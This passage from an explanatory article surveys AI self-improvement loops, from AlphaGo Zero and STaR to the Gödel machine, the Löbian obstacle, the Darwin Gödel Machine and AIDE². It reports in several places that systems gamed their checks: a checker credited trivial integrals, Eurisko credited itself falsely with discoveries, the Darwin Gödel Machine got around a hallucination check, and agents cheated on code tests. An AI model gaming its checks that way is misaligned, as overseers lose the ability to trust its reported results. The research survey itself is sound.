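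- The agent's experience has to cover everything the observer cares about. Even perfect feedback is useless for a good answer that the agent never tries.
- The agent needs enough memory and computing power, and an efficient enough way of learning.

Schaul treats the last condition as a temporary problem and concentrates on the other two. Feedback is difficult because a learning system can use it to correct its behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. If the system learns to exploit a flaw in its own scoring, it has no internal evidence that something is wrong. In 2024, Schaul thought that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback for a closed system. Collecting human preferences requires people outside the system, and the system can exploit a model trained to predict those preferences.

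Schaul's remedy is to have the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own reliable score. Something still has to judge which games are worth playing, though this may be easier than scoring every answer, because a bad game can be dropped once its effects are clear.

Schaul illustrates a closed system by imagining an agent with a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a point for every new proof that passes, and it saves useful intermediate results. Eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is roughly 17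 million lines of code and that two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its library endorsed it the next day.

This is an example of the limited reasoner's problem, because the conclusion followed from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, but nobody could reach it for 167 years. The system was not closed in Schaul's sense, since Alpöge guided the search and Claude had learned from human mathematics.

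### Sorting domains by the available check

Chen and colleagues found the strongest self-improvement where the checking is strictest. They rank the available signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided evaluation of its own work at the bottom.

Mathematical proofs have the strictest check. The proof checker Lean tests whether every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results, and it doesn't become easier to fool as the prover improves. The gap therefore doesn't close as it does when a model checks itself, although the prover can still run out of problems it can solve. Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so people have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

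A computer can run a program and measure its speed and memory use directly. Correctness is harder to measure, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a model trained to pass them may learn to do so without solving the problem. Better tests reduce this risk but rarely remove it.

Unlike proof checkers and test suites, experiments bring in new observations, which raises the limit set by the data-processing inequality. They also take time, which limits how short a round can be. As Zenil and colleagues note, a system investigating something unfamiliar also has to decide what to measure and which results are artefacts of the instruments.

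That decision already involves judgement, which has the weakest checks. Nobody can check an essay or a research plan by running it, so feedback has to come from people, who are slow, or from models, which may share the author's mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation in which repeated revision by language models mostly improved fluency and style, with less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. They add that choosing which problems to work on is a separate bottleneck, which stronger verifiers don't remove.

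## Experiments in which models train on their own improved answers

In theory, a model that judges its own answers should improve for a few rounds and then stall, while a reliable outside check should let it improve much more. The clearest success of this kind of loop is a Go program from 2017, which had such a check because the rules of Go determine who won each game. Researchers have since run similar loops with language models on arithmetic, calculus and programming. Many of these models improved quickly, then levelled off or got worse.

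### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search then runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its ratings of the moves that led there. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone. In Christiano's terms, the search amplifies the network.

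Training then distils the search back into the network by making this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's estimate of z. For each move, π is the probability the search gave it and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term trains the network to predict the actual results of games, and the second trains it to imitate the search. The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.

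In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, a new version played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, or about 200 rounds. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, or nearly 1,200 rounds.

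After the second run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, when the network played whichever move it gave the highest probability. The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 using search on 176 graphics chips. Training had therefore enabled the network to do in a single pass much of what had required search.

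The compression was far from complete, however. Search still added 2,130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning odds of about 200,000 to one if the Elo scale holds over such a wide gap. The gap during training was probably smaller, because the program had five seconds per move in the rating games and only about 0.4 seconds in training. But the search could still find better moves for the network to learn from.

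AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, but its Elo gains slowed over time. The smaller network went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, in 36 hours. The larger one finished about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee after 40 days. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain in each round as small, and nothing in the method made later rounds shorter. Getting better at Go did not make AlphaGo Zero any better at designing Go programs. People had designed its search and training procedure, and both stayed the same while the network improved.

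### Why it worked for Go

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves and score any finished game without human help. It also always had an opponent of its own strength, so the games got harder as it improved.

Other features of Go also helped. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means, so each position gave the network eight training examples. The basic rules are the same all over the board, which suits networks designed for images, and every game ends in a win or a loss.

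DeepMind soon tested whether these extra features were necessary. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general program, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess and shogi, pawns move in only one direction, some pieces can cross the whole board in one move, and games can end in a draw. AlphaZero did not use symmetry even in Go. It also updated one network continuously instead of requiring each new version to win a match.

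AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. These results show that the method did not need the symmetries of Go, although all three games have exact rules and a definite result. Training times were short partly because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, so four hours of training used more than two years of chip time.

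### Trading search for training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how this kind of loop responds to more compute. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, so Jones could measure how close each network came to perfect play.

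Each training run followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau. Jones compared the best networks at each level of training compute and found that a tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was perfect. A 500-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18, so those odds grew slightly faster than compute. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

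Jones also varied how much the trained networks searched during play. Ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search, so a program that had to examine 150 positions per move would then need to examine only about ten. This ratio was roughly constant over the range Jones tested, until there was no search left to replace.

This surprised Jones, who had expected search to take much less compute than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. The result is good evidence that distillation can turn extra thinking into lasting ability for a predictable amount of compute, at least in a simple game. The compute for each tenfold increase still came from outside the loop.

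### STaR and the problems it could not solve

For language models, a set of problems with known answers can partly replace the rules of a game. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave such problems to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and that copy attempted the problems in the next round.

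On addition problems with up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give the answers directly. On school-level word problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and to 10.7% after ten more rounds that added a technique called rationalization. In rationalization, the model saw the correct answer to a problem it had failed and tried to write reasoning that led to it.

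The loop stalled because the model learned nothing from problems it never solved. Hints helped a lot with addition, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% in one round, but they helped little with the word problems. The model also had to be good enough at the outset. GPT-2, an earlier and weaker model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

STaR's later rounds also took more training. The researchers began with 40 training steps and added 20% each round, so by the thirtieth round, when they had to cap the number, a round took about 7,900 steps. A graph of accuracy per round therefore greatly understates how much training the later progress required.

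### From 16-digit to 100-digit addition

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided STaR's problem by making the questions harder gradually. They trained a tiny transformer, with 14 million weights, on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits and trained on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits, and so on. It reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy, although nobody gave it a correct answer to any sum longer than 16 digits.

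This works because a model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit numbers too. The loop relied on the model's ability to go slightly beyond its training data, and on researchers to supply the questions in the right order. Unlike the 2018 amplification experiments, it did not split hard questions into easier ones.

Sums written in the usual order were harder. Starting from ten digits, the model got worse after a few rounds, because mistakes in one round's training data caused more mistakes in the next. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". Wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, the loop ran for 60 rounds and accuracy stayed above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

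For multiplication, they trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On problems with a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93% of the time. Voting worked because the models had started from different random weights and often made different mistakes. With voting and the length filter combined, the models progressed from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication in 31 rounds.

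In these experiments, difficulty rose by a fixed amount each round, so progress was linear. But Lee and colleagues found that the longer the problems a model had trained on, the further it could go beyond them. If a model could always handle problems 10% longer than those it had trained on, and each round used all of that extra range, length would grow exponentially, by 10% per round. Going from 20 digits to 100 would then take 17 rounds, instead of 80 at one digit per round.

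An accelerated schedule based on this idea cut the number of rounds needed to reach ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. For addition and copying, the maximum length grew by more each round. However, the researchers decided how far each round could safely go by measuring accuracy on a test set, which requires knowing the correct answers. They acknowledge that a practical system would need another way to estimate that limit.

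These curves are the most encouraging in the language-model experiments, and the addition run had not plateaued by 100 digits. But the same rule works for sums of any length, so the model did not need a new method to continue. In most fields, harder problems require new methods as well as more steps, and nobody can rank them by difficulty as neatly as sums.

### LADDER's easier integrals

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model create its own easier problems. The task was integration, which is often hard to do but easy to check. A program compared each proposed answer with a numerical calculation at five randomly chosen points.

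Researchers began with ten university-level integrals that a small Llama model could not solve. The model wrote about 500 variants of each, mostly intended to be easier, by making changes such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. It then wrote easier variants of those. Reinforcement learning on the variants raised the model's accuracy on 100 other integrals from 1% to 82%. When the researchers trained it only on the original ten, accuracy never passed 3% and fell to zero within 30 training steps.

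The jump looks especially large because Simonds and Yoshiyama chose problems that the original model could not solve but a stronger model, GPT-4o, could. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 250 training steps. The problems that the trained model still failed often required several techniques at once or an unfamiliar substitution.

LADDER is less recursive than its name suggests. The model wrote its variants once, before training, and the improved model did not write a new and harder set. The experiment was therefore a single round, and it remains untested whether further rounds would have raised the 82%.

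A second experiment used the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Training on variants of past questions raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 50% to 73%. For each question it still got wrong, the model then wrote about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps, which raised the score to 90%. The researchers counted a question as solved if any answer during those 100 steps was correct. They also restored the model's earlier weights after each question, so training on one question could not help with the next.

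The researchers also had to add rules to the checker because, in early runs, it gave the model credit for trivial answers, such as returning the integral sign itself. A model can learn to exploit loopholes even when its answers are checked by a calculation that seems objective.

### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets the problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third. A Python interpreter runs the program and checks the answer, so the labels remain reliable even when the model's reasoning is poor.

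The model also gets a reward for setting useful problems. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing. The problems can therefore become harder as the solver improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent did.

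Zhao and colleagues trained models without human-written problems, though the models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The training raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Larger models gained more, which suggests that the method depends heavily on what a model learned earlier. The two main 7-billion-parameter models also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although this training used only programming tasks.

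R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no interpreter to check its answers. Two copies of a model train in turns. One, the challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, learns to answer them. The solver's most common answer to each problem serves as the label. The challenger gets the most reward when the solver's answers agree about half the time, which pushes it towards problems where a majority vote is least reliable. The R-Zero paper estimates that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

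Scores still rose at first. The developers reported a gain of about 6.5 points in mathematics over three rounds with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. *R-Diverse* (2026) continued to five rounds and found that the average score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, which erased almost the entire gain.

The same experiment shows that the collapse can be avoided for at least five rounds. *R-Diverse* attributes it to problems that looked varied but kept exercising the same skills, and changes the method to prevent this. The new version improved in every round and reached 52.6 after the fifth. With an 8-billion-weight model it reached 56.5, compared with 53.1 for R-Zero. Five rounds are too few to tell whether this version also plateaus, and the researchers were comparing their own method with a rival's.

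### Longer runs in 2026

In other experiments, too, progress often ended around the third round. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained models to use software tools by self-play for five rounds. The smaller models usually peaked around the third, while a model with 3 billion weights was still improving at the end. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran a different method for six rounds on Qwen3-4B and found little improvement after the third. The paper's explanation is that this kind of self-play is a form of imitation, so it stops helping once the model matches what it is imitating.

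The number three is probably not special, because a round can be any amount of training, and both *R-Diverse* and the larger Tool-R0 model kept improving. But these results make it risky to extrapolate from two or three good rounds.

Reliable labels do not guarantee stability either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Chen et al., 2026) studied reinforcement learning on programming tasks with a reward that a computer could verify. It reports that the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse. Since the reward was correct, the failure came from the training process itself.

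When checks are weaker, models can learn to exploit the reward. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which majority voting at first improved both a model's answers and its labels, but long training led to a sudden collapse. A model can get perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that traced the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem-writer that had learned to exploit its own reward.

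Most of these runs used small models, and AI companies may have found ways to keep them going for longer. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see only what the companies publish. The public evidence is therefore a better guide to how such loops fail than to how far the best ones can go.

### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito, a start-up in San Francisco, released its first models in April 2025 and said it had trained them by "iterated distillation and amplification", a name taken from Christiano's scheme. The company takes amplification to mean using more computation to reach a better answer, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's loop than to a person coordinating many copies of an assistant.

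The company claimed that its first models, which had 3 to 70 billion weights, outperformed the best open models of similar size. In July 2025 it released larger models and claimed that the biggest used chains of thought 60% shorter than DeepSeek-R1's. We would expect shorter chains if distillation had worked. But the company built on other developers' open models, and its announcements compared finished models instead of showing the gain from each round. The announcements are some evidence that the method is practical, but they provide almost no evidence about whether its gains compound.

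### Whether training adds abilities

All these loops raise the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only does the second, the original model's abilities limit how far the loop can improve it, and further growth has to come from better pretraining.

Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

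1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. If training then raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it has not learned to solve a problem that it couldn't solve before.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt, but worse when given many. Training seemed to make some solutions the models could already find more common and others rarer. This fits the theory of sharpening, in which a model learns to give its highest-rated answers more often.

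Wen and colleagues replied later in 2025 that many attempts also allow many lucky guesses. They argued that original models often reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and that the trained models' advantage reappears when the reasoning must be right too. In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model never solved, however often it tried.

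LADDER also counts against the strongest form of the sceptical view. If the original model had a 1% chance of solving each of the 100 integrals, it would have solved about ten of them with ten attempts at each. It solved only two, while the trained model solved 82 with one attempt at each. Yue and colleagues allowed far more than ten attempts, though, so the original model might have solved more of the integrals with that many.

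AlphaGo Zero more clearly gained abilities that its starting model lacked. It began with random moves, and no realistic number of random games would include one played at a superhuman level. Similarly, the original model in the addition experiment could not have added 100-digit numbers by making more attempts. In both cases, each round of training made slightly harder work possible in the next.

Both sides therefore seem to be right about different kinds of training. Training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do sometimes. Training on a series of gradually harder problems can take it well beyond its starting point, provided it sometimes succeeds at each stage and the checks on its answers stay reliable. There may be limits that no such series can overcome. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found procedures models can carry out but cannot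 learn from written examples of the steps.

### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Outside check | Rounds | Shape of growth | Cause of the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | Rules of Go | Nearly 1,200 | Fast, then slower in Elo | No firm plateau; the run ended after 40 days |
| AlphaZero method in Hex | Rules of Hex | Continuous training | About 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute | Perfect play |
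| STaR, word problems | Known answers | 36, then 10 with hints | From 3.1% to 10.7% | No training signal from unsolved problems |
| Addition, last digit first | None after the first training set | About 84 | Linear per round; faster when test scores set the pace | None by 100 digits |
| Addition, usual order | None, but a filter removes short answers | 60 | Linear per round | Without the filter, errors build up |
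| LADDER, Llama model | Numerical integration | 1 | From 1% to 82%, nearly all in 250 steps | Integrals that need several techniques or unfamiliar substitutions |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Continuous training | Larger total gains in larger models | Not established |
| R-Zero, 4-billion-weight model | None; majority vote | 5 | Rise for three rounds, then a fall | Probably wrong labels and repetitive problems |
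| Reinforcement learning on code | Verifiable reward | Several training runs in sequence | Rise, then collapse | Instability in the training process |

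## Systems that reason about and rewrite themselves

AlphaGo Zero, STaR and the other systems that trained on their own answers used a fixed improvement procedure that people had written. If a system could rewrite that procedure too, each gain might make the next one easier. Theorists studied such systems long before anyone could build one, and mainly asked how a system could determine that a change to itself was an improvement. Engineers have since built systems that try each change and test the result.

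### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which scores outcomes and counts the cost of computing time. It pairs possible rewrites with attempted proofs of one kind of statement:

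expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of carrying on without it

When the machine finds a valid proof, it makes the rewrite. The rewrite can change the problem solver, the axioms, the proof searcher, or even the utility function, if the new one is better by the standards of the old one. In a world where the best policy is to press the same lever forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time.

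Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that making it now beats waiting, even though waiting would let the machine continue searching and perhaps find a better rewrite later. The machine therefore can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one. But this result holds only relative to the machine's axioms and utility function, and the machine may never find a rewrite.

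Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, because any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since people adopt useful changes without proof all the time.

Other proofs exist but take too long to find. The initial searcher runs every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. A computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 3,000 years to give that program a single step. The search is still optimal in the theoretical sense because this factor stays the same as problems get harder. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber concedes that a similar constant in a related method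 "may be huge". The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after finding the first proof with the slow one. The optimality theorem is therefore compatible with any rate of growth, including none.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. It can't check every action in advance, because an agent that could do so wouldn't need a smarter successor. It has to argue in general terms:

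1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action is good.
2. The successor uses the same proof system as the agent.
3. Whatever that system proves is true.
4. So the successor's actions will be good.

No consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove the third step about itself. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if such a system proves "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it also proves S.

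The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". If the system already accepts that S is true if provable, it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable.
2. Then "L is provable" is itself provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure.
3. L and "L is provable" together imply S, so S is provable too.
4. By the starting assumption, S is therefore true.
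5. So if L is provable, S is true. This is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
6. Having proved L, it can prove that L is provable, and S follows.

This argument holds for any statement S, so a system that could prove its own reliability for every statement could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent could give its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations the proof system would be too weak to be useful.

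Some kinds of self-improvement avoid this obstacle. An agent can still prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in half the time, because that proof doesn't require the third step. The obstacle arises when the successor will make decisions that the agent can't foresee.

### Partial answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve successors built like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found ways for an agent to do this without each generation being weaker than the last, but said these only partly solved the problem. Their methods mostly applied to agents that reason with certainty, and they called their extension to probabilities very crude.

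Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called the wider problem "Vingean reflection" in 2015, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out how hard it is to write characters smarter than their author. They discussed a case in which too much trust in a successor is as harmful as too little. An agent achieves its goal if it or any of its successors ever presses a button. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure someone presses it, the agent has no need to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

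Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses probabilities instead of proofs. The algorithm sets prices for mathematical statements, as in a betting market where a ticket pays one dollar if the statement is true. No trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The prices become sensible estimates long before proofs are available, and the algorithm learns to trust its own later estimates. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm doesn't prove that those estimates are correct. However, the algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and it produces beliefs rather than decisions about which successor to build.

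### Tests instead of proofs

In practice, engineers test a change and keep it if the results are good, but tests provide weaker assurance than proofs. If a rewritten system passes 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million decisions, and more if those decisions are unlike the tests. That failure rate may be acceptable for a coding tool, but not for a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a bigger problem for safety than for growth, since evolution and software companies have made great progress without proofs.

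Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. It starts with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the best one. The researchers then applied the improver to its own code. The language model and the scoring method stayed fixed, so each round required only model calls and test runs.

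STOP is unusual because the researchers scored each improver by the quality of the programs it improved, which directly measures its ability to improve programs. With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds and came up with search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse on average. Whether the improver got better or worse therefore depended on the model, which the loop couldn't change.

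### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the changes that a complete coding agent makes to its own code. The first agent has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a second model reads the logs of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

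When selecting parents, the system gives more weight to agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks gets about ten times as much weight as one that solves 20%, but an agent's weight halves after one working offspring and falls to a tenth of its original value after nine. Agents with mediocre scores can therefore still be selected, and the best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance.

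After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had rewritten their tools and working methods, for example to replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The language models and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the researchers described the cost of model calls as significant.

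They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for the smaller sample used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive; the latest working agent modifies itself | 23% | 14% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The system always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
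| Full system | 50% | 38% |

Self-modification mattered, but most of the gain didn't require it. When the original agent made every change, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The archive mattered more, since almost all the progress disappeared without it.

Some evidence also suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the version where the original agent made every change. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain its ten-point advantage over that version. These results are evidence that self-modification helps the search continue for longer, but not that progress speeds up.

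The team that built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' system, found that an agent's own score on coding tests was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent that is better at coding tests is also better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because rewriting an agent is a coding task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by its whole family of descendants. For example, an agent that scores 40% but whose descendants reach 55% is a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose descendants never pass 46%.

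### Editing the improver and the examiner

Some other self-modifying systems make more of the loop editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, an outer research loop reads an inner loop's code and records, then writes new search methods for it. Both loops use the same language model, so a smarter outer model can't explain the improvement, although the outer loop uses extra computation.

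The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the judge that scores its agents. An agent that trains against a fixed judge may eventually satisfy it without getting any better. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes how the system keeps the judge fixed for a while, then replaces it and discards its scores if a new one does better on examples with trusted answers. The system's agents for writing scientific papers had acceptance rates about 1.8 times those of earlier self-improving agents. Since a panel of AI judges decided which papers to accept, this is weaker evidence than a score from running code. But the method addresses a real cause of stalling, because a judge that improves along with the agent can keep finding mistakes, although the trusted examples still come from outside the loop.

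### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. Gemini models write variations of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best become starting points for further variations. People supply the initial program and the test.

Some of those programs help to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve sped up one of them, a matrix multiplication routine, by 23% on average, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. DeepMind reported that this kind of work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' time. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, its output contributed to training its own successor.

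However, the contribution was small. These figures suggest that the routine took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. The developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop took months. They did not show that training a model 1% faster made the next AlphaEvolve any better at finding improvements, and an effect that small would be hard to detect. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that the loop exists, but not that its gains compound.

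### AIDE²

In July 2026, the start-up Weco published a more direct test. Its system, AIDE², has an inner agent that writes and tests code for tasks such as training machine learning models, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner one. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's report, the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Both models, the outer agent's code and the spending limit for each evaluation stayed fixed during the run.

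The outer agent made 100 attempts over eight days. About 90% of its changes failed to beat the previous best, but it found seven successively better versions. The two best, AIDE47 and AIDE85, outperformed an agent that Weco's engineers had refined for two years, including on weather forecasting, which the loop had never used to select versions. AIDE85 used prompts one sixteenth as long and spent the savings on more search. Every version had the same dollar budget, so extra spending doesn't explain the gains.

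Weco then tested whether the improved agent was a better improver by giving AIDE47 the outer agent's job. AIDE47 levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but its final results were not significantly better. It may therefore have been a faster improver without being able to get further. Measurements from nested loops are noisy, so the test could have missed a small advantage. Weco did not claim to have reached "Ignition", which it had defined as the point at which a system improves its own ability to improve.

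Weco also selected agents on scores that they couldn't see while working. On a separate test of low-level code for graphics chips, cheating fell from 63% for the starting agent to 34% for AIDE85, compared with 42% for the human-tuned agent. Cheating is an old problem for self-modifying systems, which is why they need tests they can't modify. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, learned to credit itself falsely with discoveries, as 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) recounts. The Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check for hallucinations, or made-up results, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026).

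### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that these loops stall because the models lack introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation and the effects of possible changes to it. They compare this to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

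Their mathematics starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of its own code. They construct programs that simulate themselves and prove that, under certain assumptions, such programs are equivalent to Gödel machines. They also prove that no procedure can always decide whether a change is an improvement. After reviewing experiments, they conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", such as a partial ability to monitor their own reasoning.

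The theorems concern what a program can do in principle, and the paper acknowledges that its claim about language models doesn't follow from them. It also gives no numerical measure of the threshold, so we can't check how far any model is from it. The paper suggests that introspection may be necessary for complete self-improvement without outside help, but real self-improvement loops get help from tests and people. AlphaGo Zero improved through more than a thousand rounds without any model of how its own network worked. A coding agent can also read its own source code and run a modified copy, which is a practical substitute for simulating the change internally.

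Better self-knowledge might still speed up a self-improvement loop. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code, and AIDE² rejected nine changes in ten. An agent that could predict which changes would fail would need fewer tests. Introspection therefore looks more like one ability that affects the speed of improvement than a threshold between growth and decline.

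### Why a fixed model sets a limit

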